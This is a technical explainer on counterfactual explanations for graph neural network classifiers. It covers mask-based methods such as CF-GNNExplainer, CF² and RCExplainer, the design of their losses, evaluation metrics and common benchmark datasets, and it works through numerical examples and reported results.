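# Learning-based counterfactual explanations for graph neural networks: perturbation matrices, reinforcement learning, VAEs, GANs and diffusion

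## What is a counterfactual explanation of a graph classifier, and why is it hard to find?

A counterfactual explanation of a graph classifier is a slightly altered copy of an input graph that the classifier labels differently from the original. The input may be a molecule, a network of citations or the grammatical structure of a sentence. The classifier is usually a graph neural network, which takes nodes and their connections as input. People use these networks in drug discovery, fraud detection and recommendation, but a reader can't tell from their layers of nonlinear arithmetic why one molecule was labelled harmful and another harmless. With a counterfactual, the reader can see, for example, that the classifier would no longer label a molecule a carcinogen if three particular bonds were removed.

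The change has to be small for the explanation to be useful. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a refused loan. It would be true but useless to tell the customer that a millionaire would have got the loan, whereas telling them that another 1,000 dollars in their account would have been enough gives them something to act on.

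### From a molecule to a label

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. The example throughout this section is the molecule 5-nitroacenaphthene, with its atoms as nodes and its bonds as edges. Excluding hydrogen, the molecule has 15 atoms (twelve carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens) and 17 bonds, which form three fused carbon rings with a nitro group, NO₂, attached to one of them.

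Two matrices hold this information. The adjacency matrix $A$ has 15 rows and 15 columns, with $A_{ij}=1$ if a bond joins atoms $i$ and $j$ and $0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per atom. If its columns represent carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, in that order, the nitrogen atom's row is $(0,1,0)$.

A graph neural network turns these matrices into a label by message passing, in which every node repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, write one round, or layer, as

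$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UP}\big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}(\{h_j^{(l-1)} : j \in N_i\})\big), \qquad h_i^{(0)} = x_i .$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $i$ after layer $l$, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, AGG combines the neighbours' numbers and UP merges the result with the node's own. If AGG is a sum, the nitrogen collects $(1,0,2)$ in the first round, for one carbon and two oxygens, and the ring carbon next to it collects $(2,1,0)$. In the second round that carbon receives the nitrogen's updated numbers, which now depend on the oxygens two bonds away from the carbon. After $l$ layers, each node's representation depends on everything within $l$ steps of it and nothing farther away.

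Most experiments in this field use a graph convolutional network, or GCN, whose layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big).$$

The rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the node representations. The identity matrix $I$ lets each node keep its own information, and $D$, which holds each node's number of connections, evens out their influence. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026), for example, explain a three-layer GCN on every dataset in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*.

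For node classification, the network uses each node's final representation to predict that node's label, such as the research topic of a paper in a citation network. For graph classification, a readout step first combines the representations of all the nodes, often by summing or averaging them, and the network then predicts one label for the whole graph. Below, $f(G)$ is the label the trained classifier $f$ gives to graph $G$, and $p_y(G)$ is the probability it assigns to label $y$.

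### Factual and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier $f$ on an input graph $G$ is a graph $G'$ close to $G$ with a different label, so that $f(G')\neq f(G)$. A factual explanation, the older kind, is a subgraph $G^F$ of the input that supports the label, so that $f(G^F)=f(G)$. For example, if the classifier labels 5-nitroacenaphthene a carcinogen, a factual explainer might return the nitrobenzene part, which is the nitro group and the ring that carries it, with nine atoms and nine bonds in total.

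Several methods derive a counterfactual from a factual explanation by deleting the subgraph it identifies. This tends to remove more of the graph than necessary. In a drawing by Prado-Romero and colleagues, cutting out nitrobenzene removes most of the molecule's rings, while deleting three bonds is enough to break the pattern. The drawing is an illustration, not an experimental result, and even three deletions may be too many, because cutting the one bond between the ring and the nitrogen detaches the nitro group. Whether that single cut changes the label depends on what the classifier has learned, and the only way to find out is to run $f$ on the cut molecule.

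A factual explanation also contains only parts of the input graph, so it cannot include anything missing from that graph. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, describe a network of drug interactions in which a classifier predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. Adding an edge between A and a third drug, C, would change the prediction to a raised risk of hypersensitivity. Doctors know the network is incomplete, so if a patient already takes C, that edge is worth investigating. A method that only deletes edges could not have found it. Some labels also cannot be reached by deletion. For example, if $f$ separates graphs with cycles from graphs without, deleting parts of a tree cannot change its label, because deletion cannot create a cycle.

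### What the search minimises

Nearly all methods state the task as minimising a loss with two parts. In the form that Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, use,

$$\mathcal{L}(G') = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(G,G') + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(G,G').$$

The prediction term pushes the label away from the original, the distance term keeps $G'$ near $G$, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

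The weight $\beta$ can determine whether the counterfactual has a lower loss than the original molecule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $f$ gives "carcinogen" a probability of 0.95 for the original and 0.20 after three deletions. If the prediction term is the probability of the original label and the distance is the number of edits, the original has a loss of 0.95 and the counterfactual has a loss of $0.20+3\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the counterfactual's loss is 0.50, so it is preferred. At $\beta=0.3$ its loss rises to 1.10, so leaving the molecule unchanged is better.

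Lowering $\beta$ cures that case, but some losses are beyond such a cure. Prado-Romero and colleagues discuss the following one, where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\mathbb{1}[f(G)=f(G')]\cdot \mathcal{D}_{\text{pred}}(f(G),f(G')) + \beta\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{inst}}(G,G').$$

Both distances are zero when $G'=G$ and neither can be negative, so the unchanged input minimises the loss for every positive $\beta$. The three-deletion counterfactual also has a prediction term of zero, because its label has flipped, but its edits add $3\beta$ to the loss. If an edit lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 without flipping the label, the prediction term increases the loss, so minimisation pushes the graph back towards the original. The survey presents this formula as a rewriting of CF-GNNExplainer's loss, but the original has a minus sign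 in front of the prediction term, so minimising it pushes the probability further down.

Two safeguards are common. The first minimises distance only over graphs that satisfy $f(G')\neq f(G)$, so any solution must change the label. The second keeps a soft loss to guide the search, but runs $f$ on every candidate and saves only those whose label has changed.

With more than two classes, "the closest counterfactual" becomes ambiguous, since a different graph may be closest for each target label. Prado-Romero and colleagues therefore define a set. Let $S(G,G')$ measure similarity and let $c=f(G)$. For each other class $c'$, find the greatest similarity that any graph of that class attains:

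$$s(c',G)=\max\{S(G,G') : G'\neq G,\ f(G')=c'\}.$$

The minimal counterfactuals of $G$ are all the graphs that reach this value for some $c'\neq c$. The global minimal counterfactual is the most similar graph among them. If a five-class sentiment model rates a sentence "very negative", its global minimal counterfactual may only be rated "negative". A user who wants to know what would have made the sentence positive needs the counterfactual for the positive class. The condition $G'\neq G$ also excludes the trivial answer, $G$ itself.

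### Why the search is hard

An undirected graph with 25 nodes has $25\times 24/2 = 300$ pairs of nodes, and flipping any pair, from joined to separate or the reverse, is one possible edit. If the graph has 25 edges, the number of ways to choose exactly four edits is

$$\binom{300}{4} = 330{,}791{,}175, \qquad\text{against}\qquad \binom{25}{4} = 12{,}650$$

if the method may only delete. At a thousandth of a second per run of the classifier, the deletions take 13 seconds to check and the full set takes almost four days. Without a limit on the number of edits, deletions alone give $2^{25}$ graphs, about 34 million, whereas additions and deletions together give $2^{300}$, a number with 91 digits. This goes a long way towards explaining why the early methods only deleted edges. Changes of atom type or bond type multiply the count again.

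A search must visit more of this space when the nearest graph with a different label is more edits away. Villia and colleagues ran a baseline that tries combinations of up to two edge deletions and two edge additions until the label flips, which means up to 12.4 million candidates for a graph of this size. On BA-2Motifs, a set of synthetic graphs with 25 nodes each, a single edit always sufficed, so the baseline found a counterfactual for every graph, in a fifth of a second on average. It also succeeded on every graph in two other synthetic sets with graphs of the same size, but some graphs needed more than one edit (the averages were 1.24 and 1.27), and the time rose to 13 or 14 seconds per graph. On drug-like molecules of nearly the same size, it took 43 seconds per graph and found a counterfactual for only 65 per cent.

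The natural alternative to trying everything is gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. It computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each number, then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. But an edge is either present or absent, so it cannot change by a small step. The GCN formula can be evaluated and differentiated at an adjacency entry of 0.97, but a molecule cannot contain 0.97 of a bond. Rounding the entry produces a valid graph but removes the slope that gradient descent needs. For example, moving the entry from 0.97 to 0.94 does not change the rounded graph, so the loss stays the same. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the rounding threshold, where it does not exist.

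Learned methods get around this in several ways. Lucic and colleagues round a matrix of real numbers to decide which edges to keep, but apply the gradient to the unrounded numbers. Other methods learn a probability for each edge and sample graphs from those probabilities, or avoid gradients through the graph and learn from rewards for whole edits.

The arbitrary numbering of the nodes causes a further difficulty. The 15 atoms of the example can be numbered in about 1.3 trillion ways, nearly all of which give a different adjacency matrix for the same molecule. A method that edits its input in place keeps the numbering, so it can count edits entry by entry. A model that generates a new graph from scratch must match the new nodes to the old ones before the changes can be counted.

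### Measuring a counterfactual

Validity is the share of input graphs for which a method finds at least one counterfactual. Explanation size is the number of edits between the input and the counterfactual, which for edges is

$$\sum_{u<v} |a_{uv}-a'_{uv}|,$$

where $a_{uv}$ and $a'_{uv}$ are entries of the two adjacency matrices. Summing over all ordered pairs instead would count every edge of an undirected graph twice. Authors usually average the size over successful cases only, so a method that solves just the easy inputs can look economical.

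In this report, sparsity is the share of the input graph left unchanged, which is one minus the number of edits divided by the size of the graph. Three deletions from the molecule give $1-3/17=0.82$ if size means bonds, and $1-3/32=0.91$ if it means atoms and bonds together. Papers also differ on whether higher or lower sparsity is better. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of factual methods, treats higher as better. Prado-Romero and colleagues use the word for the share that changes, so lower is better, and the result tables in *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also mark lower as better. Under this definition the score can exceed 1. In tests by Prado-Romero and colleagues, one generative method averaged 1.26 on small tree-like graphs, so on average it made more edits than the graphs had nodes and edges.

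The probability drop is $p_y(G)-p_y(G')$, where $y$ is the original label. For the invented molecule, it is $0.95-0.20=0.75$. The drop shows whether the counterfactual has crossed the boundary narrowly or by a wide margin. Runtime is the time needed per explanation, with training time given separately for methods that train a model first. Some authors also count calls to the classifier, which do not depend on the hardware.

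Many papers call the probability drop "fidelity", but others use the word for different quantities and even in opposite directions. The table applies each usage to the invented molecule, assuming it really is a carcinogen.

| Source | What "fidelity" measures | Better | Score for the molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villia and colleagues | Probability drop | High | 0.75 |
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, "Fidelity+" | Fall in probability (or accuracy) when the important part is removed | High | 0.75 |
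| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, "Fidelity−" | The same fall when only the important part is kept | Low | Needs another run of $f$ |
| Lucic and colleagues | Share of inputs whose label stays the same | Low | 0 |
| Prado-Romero and colleagues | 1 if $f$ labels the input correctly, otherwise 0; minus 1 if the counterfactual gets the true label | High | 1 |

A fidelity of 0.00 is thus a perfect result in the CF-GNNExplainer paper, where random deletion achieves it, and a failure in the comparative study. Under the definition in the last row, the classifier's mistakes also lower the explainer's score. If a two-class classifier mislabels the input, any successful counterfactual gets the true label and scores −1. On brain-scan graphs, where the classifier was right 79 per cent of the time, a method that flipped every label scored only 0.54.

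None of these measures can distinguish an informative change from one that merely causes the classifier to make an error. That requires a separate test, such as surrogate agreement, which is the share of successful counterfactuals that also flip the prediction of a second, separately trained classifier.

### The usual test data

Synthetic graphs are popular because their makers know which pattern determines each label. Each graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes and consists of a random base plus a planted pattern, or motif, which is a five-node ring for one label and a five-node "house" for the other. A good counterfactual should alter the motif and leave the base alone. BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles do the same for node classification, with houses or six-node rings attached to one large graph. A trained classifier may have learned some other regularity, however, so the motif is only a proxy for what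 the classifier uses.

Molecules are the most common kind of real data. MUTAG labels compounds by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, an effect that chemists link to carbon rings and NO₂ groups. BBBP labels compounds by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. The citation networks Cora (2,708 papers, seven topics) and PubMed (19,717 papers, three topics) are used to test node classification. In Graph-SST5 and Graph-Twitter, each graph represents a sentence, with words as nodes, grammatical dependencies as edges and a sentiment rating as the label.

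The classifiers used in these tests vary widely in accuracy. Villia and colleagues trained classifiers for their completion-aware method that reached 98 per cent accuracy on BA-2Motifs and 50.5 per cent on the five-class Graph-SST5 dataset. A counterfactual for a Graph-SST5 sentence may therefore reflect the classifier's behaviour faithfully but be little help in understanding sentiment.

### Families of methods

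Prado-Romero and colleagues first separate methods that explain a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset from methods that explain one input at a time. They then sort the single-input methods by how they find the counterfactual.

Search methods search a collection of existing graphs for the most similar one with a different label. The result is always a real graph, but it can be very different from the input. On the brain-scan data, whose graphs average 656 edges, the nearest real example was about 1,012 edits from the input. Heuristic methods edit the input by a fixed rule. One flips edges at random until the label changes, then undoes as many flips as it can. On the same data, it needed about ten edits. But it did badly on other datasets and failed on every molecule in BBBP.

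Learned methods adjust their edits, or a model that proposes edits, according to how the classifier responds. The survey divides them into perturbation-matrix, reinforcement-learning and generative methods, and the generative group has since grown enough to split into three. That makes five families:

- Perturbation-matrix methods use gradient descent to learn a mask over the adjacency matrix that says which entries to keep and which to change.
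- Reinforcement-learning methods train an agent that edits the graph one step at a time and collects a reward for changing the label while staying close to the input.
- Variational autoencoders compress a graph into a short list of numbers and decode from it a similar graph with the desired label.
- Adversarial generators learn to produce graphs that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real members of the target class.
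- Discrete diffusion models learn to remove random edits from corrupted graphs, and use that skill to build counterfactuals.

The line between search methods and learned methods is partly subjective. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) classifies the reinforcement-learning method MEG as search because its agent explores possible molecules, while Prado-Romero and colleagues classify it as learned.

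A difference with larger practical consequences concerns when the learning happens. Per-instance optimisation solves a new problem for every graph:

$$G'^{*}=\arg\min_{G'}\mathcal{L}(G,G').$$

CF-GNNExplainer works this way. In the best setting its authors found, it runs 500 rounds of updates for each node it explains, and the matrix it learns is of no use for the next node. MEG likewise optimises afresh for each molecule. An amortised generator $g_\theta$ instead spends its effort in advance, by finding parameters $\theta$ that do well on many training graphs at once,

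$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(G_i,\,g_\theta(G_i)),$$

and then produces a counterfactual for a new graph by computing $g_{\theta^*}(G)$. Autoencoders and adversarial generators usually belong here. If training takes an hour and each explanation then takes 0.1 seconds, against 10 seconds for per-instance optimisation, the generator pays for itself from the 364th graph onwards.

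Some methods combine the two. The completion-aware method of Villia and colleagues trains its edge-adding model once, but for each new graph it still samples many combinations of edits and runs a separate factual explainer to choose deletions. The explainer step alone took 33 seconds per graph on BA-2Motifs. Amortisation also requires a collection of graphs to train the generator, which the owner of medical or commercial data may refuse to share, whereas per-instance optimisation can work with just the classifier and the graph being explained.

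## How does a learned mask choose which edges to delete?

A mask method assigns a number to every edge, adjusts the numbers by gradient descent and deletes the edges whose numbers fall below a threshold. CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic et al., 2022) is the simplest of these methods and a common baseline for later ones. It explains the label of one node at a time and uses only the part of the graph that can influence that label, a neighbourhood with adjacency matrix $A_v$.

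### From real numbers to deleted edges

The numbers form a matrix $\hat P$ of the same size as $A_v$. Every entry starts at 1, and each round of the search has five steps:

1. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1.
2. Rounding produces the perturbation matrix $P$. An entry becomes 1 if its sigmoid is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Since $\sigma(0)=0.5$, an edge disappears when its entry in $\hat P$ drops below zero.
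3. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry gives a candidate graph, $\bar A_v = P\odot A_v$. A zero in $A_v$ stays zero whatever $P$ contains, so the method can delete edges but never add one.
4. The classifier $f$ labels the node in the candidate graph. If the label has changed and the candidate has no more deletions than the best one so far, the method records it as the new best.
5. Gradient descent updates $\hat P$.

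In an undirected graph, each pair of nodes has a single number, which the method copies into both halves of the matrix. The mask does not change the identity matrix in the GCN formula, so a node always keeps its own features.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{1}[f(\bar v)=f(v)]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\log p_y(\bar v),$$

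where $\bar v$ is the node in the candidate graph, $y$ is its original label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ is the number of deleted edges. As long as the label is unchanged, the prediction term equals $\log p_y(\bar v)$, so the search lowers the probability of the old label. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient to $\hat P$, but minimising the loss means subtracting it.)

When the label flips, the prediction term switches off and only the distance term remains. That term pushes the entries of deleted edges back up. An edge may then return and restore the old label, which switches the prediction term on again. The search can move back and forth across the classifier's decision boundary until its rounds run out, and its last candidate may well have the original label. The method therefore needs to record the best candidate. If no candidate changed the label, the method returns nothing.

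### A node with three neighbours

Suppose a node has three neighbours, a, b and c, with the values 2, 1 and −1. The classifier adds up the neighbours' values and a bias of −0.5, and assigns label 1 if the total is positive. The total is 1.5, so the node gets label 1. Deleting the edge to b leaves 0.5 and deleting the edge to c leaves 2.5, so neither changes the label. Deleting the edge to a leaves −0.5, which makes it the only single deletion that changes the label.

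To see how gradient descent finds it, let $m_a$, $m_b$ and $m_c$ be the sigmoids of the three mask entries, and compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. The score is

$$s = 2m_a + m_b - m_c - 0.5,$$

and the probability of label 1 is $p=\sigma(s)$. At the start every mask entry is 1, so each $m$ is 0.731, the score is 0.962 and $p$ is 0.724. By the chain rule, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the mask entry of neighbour $i$, whose value is $w_i$, is

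$$(1-p)\cdot m_i(1-m_i)\cdot w_i = 0.276\times 0.197\times w_i .$$

The first two factors start out the same for all three edges, so only the neighbours' values determine which entry moves fastest at first. Descent subtracts the gradient, so a positive number in the table below lowers the mask entry and brings the edge closer to deletion.

| Neighbour | Value | Gradient of the prediction term | Gradient including the distance term ($\beta=0.5$) |
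|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.109 | 0.010 |
| b | 1 | 0.054 | −0.044 |
| c | −1 | −0.054 | −0.153 |

With the prediction term alone and a step size of 0.1, the entry for a falls below zero after about 65 rounds. By then the entry for b has dropped only to 0.53, and the entry for c has risen to 1.39. The rounded mask deletes the edge to a, which changes the classifier's total to −0.5 and flips the label.

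The distance term makes the search more selective. If it also uses the unrounded masks, it pushes every entry up with the same initial force, and an entry falls only if $(1-p)\,w_i$ exceeds $\beta$. At the start, this requires $w_i$ to be above 1.81, so only the entry for a moves towards deletion, and it takes roughly four times as many rounds to be deleted.

This classifier is simpler than a GCN because it adds its neighbours' messages without adjusting for how many there are. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) proves that with plain sums, deleting an edge is equivalent to setting its message to zero. In a network that normalises by degree, a deletion also changes the weights of the surviving edges. If the example's classifier averaged its neighbours, deleting c would raise the weights of a and b from a third to a half each, for a score of $1.5-0.5=1.0$.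 Setting c's message to zero but keeping its edge would give $1.0-0.5=0.5$. CF-GNNExplainer recalculates the degrees after each deletion, so its gradient includes the change in weights, and the edge with the largest message is not always the one whose mask value falls fastest.

### The original test

Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic graphs: Tree-Cycles, BA-Shapes, and Tree-Grid, which attaches three-by-three grids to a binary tree. The classifiers were three-layer GCNs with at least 87 per cent accuracy. One baseline drew 500 random masks in the chosen setting and kept the smallest set of deletions that flipped the label. Another removed every edge among the node and its immediate neighbours. Each cell of the table gives validity, followed by the average number of deletions.

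| Method | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 79%, 2.09 | 93%, 1.47 | 61%, 2.39 |
| Random masks | 100%, 4.70 | 100%, 9.06 | 100%, 503.31 |
| Cutting the node off | 54%, 2.11 | 39%, 2.27 | 79%, 10.56 |

The random masks changed the prediction for every node, but on BA-Shapes they deleted 503 edges on average, close to half of the 1,106 in a typical neighbourhood. That is too many to be a useful explanation. These results do show that every node in all three datasets had a counterfactual that only required deleting edges. So when CF-GNNExplainer failed to find one, as it did for 39 per cent of nodes on BA-Shapes, its search had missed a counterfactual that existed.

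For nodes that the classifier placed inside a motif, the deleted edges all belonged to that motif in 94 to 96 per cent of CF-GNNExplainer's counterfactuals, against 17 to 77 per cent for the random masks. Another baseline deleted the edges that GNNExplainer, a factual method, ranked as most important. Even with the best choice of how many edges to delete, it changed the predicted label of only 45, 65 and 19 per cent of nodes on the three datasets. The edges that together support a label are often not the ones whose deletion changes it.

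Each round updates a matrix with $N^2$ entries, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the neighbourhood, so the running time for $K$ rounds grows as $O(KN^2)$. With 500 rounds, a neighbourhood of average size takes about 183,000 entry updates on Tree-Cycles (19 nodes) and 46 million on BA-Shapes (304 nodes).

For small neighbourhoods, trying every deletion can take less computation than learning a mask. A Tree-Cycles neighbourhood has about 19 edges, so there are only 190 ways to delete one or two of them, and trying them all takes fewer runs of the classifier than 500 rounds of gradient descent. On BA-Shapes there are about 225 million ways to delete three edges, so the learned mask is worth its added complexity, although it also failed most often on that dataset.

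### CF²: deletions that also support the label

A small deletion can flip a label without revealing much of what the classifier relied on. If $f$ recognises nitrobenzene, breaking the pattern at one point may flip the label, and the explanation then shows only a fragment of the pattern. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduces CF² (for "counterfactual and factual"), which looks for a subgraph that keeps the original label on its own and whose removal makes the rest of the graph lose that label.

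The mask $M$ in CF² works the opposite way round from $P$: an entry near 1 puts an edge into the explanation, and the counterfactual is what remains after its removal. Let $G_M$ be the explanation, with adjacency matrix $A\odot M$, and $G_{-M}$ the remainder, with matrix $A-A\odot M$. The factual strength of the explanation is $p_y(G_M)$ and its counterfactual strength is $-p_y(G_{-M})$, so higher is better for both. If $r$ is the most probable label other than $y$, the two requirements become

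$$\mathcal{L}_f=\max\big(0,\ \gamma+p_r(G_M)-p_y(G_M)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_c=\max\big(0,\ \gamma+p_y(G_{-M})-p_r(G_{-M})\big).$$

With the margin $\gamma$ at 0.5, as in the paper, $\mathcal{L}_f$ reaches zero when the original label leads by at least 0.5 in the explanation, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ reaches zero when it trails by at least 0.5 in the remainder. For two classes, that means probabilities of at least 0.75 and at most 0.25. CF² then minimises

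$$\|M\|_1+\|F\|_1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_c\big),$$

where $F$ is a similar mask over node features and the first two terms add up the entries of the masks, which keeps the explanation small. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6, slightly favouring the factual side. After the optimisation, CF² keeps the edges whose mask values exceed 0.5.

For the node with three neighbours, deleting the edge to a lowers the probability of label 1 to 0.38. This flips the label, but label 1 trails by only 0.24, which is less than the margin, so $\mathcal{L}_c$ is still 0.26. Deleting the edge to b as well lowers the probability to 0.18 and $\mathcal{L}_c$ to zero. The second deletion adds 1 to the size term and reduces the weighted $\mathcal{L}_c$ term by $0.4\times0.255\,\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is above about 10, and the paper's values range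 from 20 to 1,000. CF² would therefore return both edges that support the label, even though deleting the edge to a is enough to flip it.

The experiments show the same tendency. Tan and colleagues measured how often removing the explanation flips the label (the method's validity) and how often the explanation alone preserves the label. NCI1 is a set of 4,110 compounds labelled by their activity against lung cancer cells. Mutag₀ is a subset of a 4,337-molecule mutagenicity dataset.

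| Dataset | Method | Removal flips the label | Explanation alone keeps it | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag₀ | CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 7.7 |
| Mutag₀ | CF² | 97.4% | 100% | 15.0 |
| NCI1 | CF-GNNExplainer | 97.1% | 31.4% | 7.8 |
| NCI1 | CF² | 100% | 63.8% | 17.7 |
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 100% | 31.9% | 3.4 |
| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 100% | 81.9% | 5.8 |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 75.3% | 41.1% | 5.8 |
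| BA-Shapes | CF² | 76.7% | 68.2% | 6.2 |

CF² hardly improves validity over CF-GNNExplainer, and on the molecules it deletes about twice as many bonds, but it covers more of the relevant pattern. On Mutag₀, its explanations contained 89 per cent of the bonds in the nitrobenzene pattern, against 39 per cent for CF-GNNExplainer, while the share of selected bonds that belonged to the pattern was almost the same (65 and 66 per cent). CF² is therefore the better choice for seeing the whole pattern, but CF-GNNExplainer is better for finding the smallest change that alters the prediction.

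Mutag₀ is also an unusually clean test, because Tan and colleagues kept only the mutagens that contain nitrobenzene and the non-mutagens that don't, so the pattern separates the classes perfectly. In the full dataset, only 448 of 2,401 mutagens contain nitrobenzene. CF²'s validity figures have not carried over well either. When Chen, He and colleagues reran CF² on Tree-Cycles in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, it flipped 58 per cent of the labels.

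### RCExplainer: one mask generator for many graphs

CF-GNNExplainer and CF² optimise each explanation separately, so an accidental feature of one graph can shape its explanation. Adding a few irrelevant edges may then change the explanation even when the prediction stays the same. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with RCExplainer, which trains one mask generator on many graphs and bases its loss on boundaries that those graphs share.

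The boundaries come from the last part of the classifier, which computes the label from the graph's embedding $e(G)$, the list of numbers that the readout step produces. If the layers in this part use piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, flat boundaries divide the space of embeddings into regions, and all graphs within one region get the same label. There are far too many boundaries to list, so RCExplainer samples 50 per class. For each sampled graph it takes the gap between the scores of the two leading classes and extends it as a linear function,

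$$B_i(G)=w_i^{\top}e(G)+b_i .$$

The boundary is where this function equals zero, and its sign tells on which side a graph lies.

A greedy procedure combines boundaries into decision regions. Each region starts with no boundaries, and the procedure repeatedly adds the one that excludes the most graphs of other classes while excluding the fewest of the class in question. When the region is pure enough, the procedure sets its graphs aside and builds another region from the remaining graphs, until every graph belongs to a region.

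The mask generator is a small neural network. For each edge it reads the classifier's representations of the two end nodes and outputs $M_{ij}$, the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. With $G_M$ and $G_{-M}$ as in CF², except that the masks are now edge weights between 0 and 1, training minimises

$$\sum_{G}\Big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}}+\beta\,\|M\|_1+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}\Big],$$

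$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(-B_i(G)\,B_i(G_M)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}}=\min_i\ \sigma\big(B_i(G)\,B_i(G_{-M})\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of boundaries around the region that contains $G$. The product of two values of $B_i$ is positive if both graphs lie on the same side of a boundary. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$ is therefore small when the explanation stays on the input's side of every boundary, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}}$ is small when the remainder has crossed at least one. For example, if $B_i(G)=2$, a remainder at $+1$ gives $\sigma(2)=0.88$ and a remainder at $-1$ gives $\sigma(-2)=0.12$. The entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, so that the weighted graphs used in training resemble the ones that remain after rounding at 0.5.

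Bajaj and colleagues tested how stable the explanations were by randomly altering node features and adding or deleting edges. They kept only the altered graphs whose prediction did not change, explained each graph before and after the alteration, and measured how well the new mask values separated the original eight top-ranked edges from the rest. RCExplainer was the most stable method on BA-2Motifs, NCI1 and Mutagenicity, although PGExplainer, a factual method that also trains one generator for many graphs, came close on Mutagenicity.

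A version trained with the classifier's probabilities in place of the boundaries was much less stable on BA-2Motifs and NCI1, so the boundaries add stability beyond what the shared training provides.

RCExplainer also caused the largest probability drop at every level of sparsity in the comparison. Once trained, it took 0.01 seconds per Mutagenicity graph, while CF-GNNExplainer took 4.6 seconds.

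However, a large drop in probability doesn't always change the predicted class, and the paper doesn't report validity. RCExplainer outputs the edges with mask values above 0.5 and, unlike CF-GNNExplainer, doesn't run the classifier to check the result. Crossing a decision boundary doesn't guarantee a change of class either, because one class can occupy several regions. The measured drop also depends on how edges are removed. Bajaj and colleagues blocked the messages along the selected edges, which in a GCN differs from deleting them. Di Mauro and colleagues compared a ranking of edges built by deletion with one built by blocking, and each ranking scored better under its own operation in nine of eleven combinations of dataset and network.

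When there are more than two classes, restricting the loss to the boundary between two of them explains why the graph belongs to one and not the other. Bajaj and colleagues built a three-class dataset in which every graph contains two motifs and each pair of classes shares one. For a graph in the first class, using the boundary with the second class identified the motif that the second class lacks, and using the boundary with the third class identified the other motif.

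Stability under random noise does not guarantee that an explanation will survive deliberate changes to the graph. In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) require an explanation to remain both factual and counterfactual no matter which pairs of nodes, up to $k$ of them, an opponent flips. They prove that even checking this property is co-NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist.

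### Labels that deletion cannot flip

A better search does not help if no set of deletions changes the label. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple condition for this in a classifier that adds up its neighbours' contributions, like the one in the example. Suppose every neighbour's contribution to the current label is zero or positive. If the bias plus the smallest contribution is positive, the label does not change as long as at least one neighbour remains.

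Changing the value of neighbour c from −1 to 1 produces such a case. The contributions are now 2, 1 and 1, and the bias is −0.5, so keeping any one neighbour leaves the total at 0.5 or more. Deletion flips the label only if it removes every edge, whereas adding one edge to a node with the value −4 would also flip it. With a bias of +0.5, even deleting every edge would fail. Zhang and colleagues also describe a loan model that approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her, and deleting connections only takes her further from approval.

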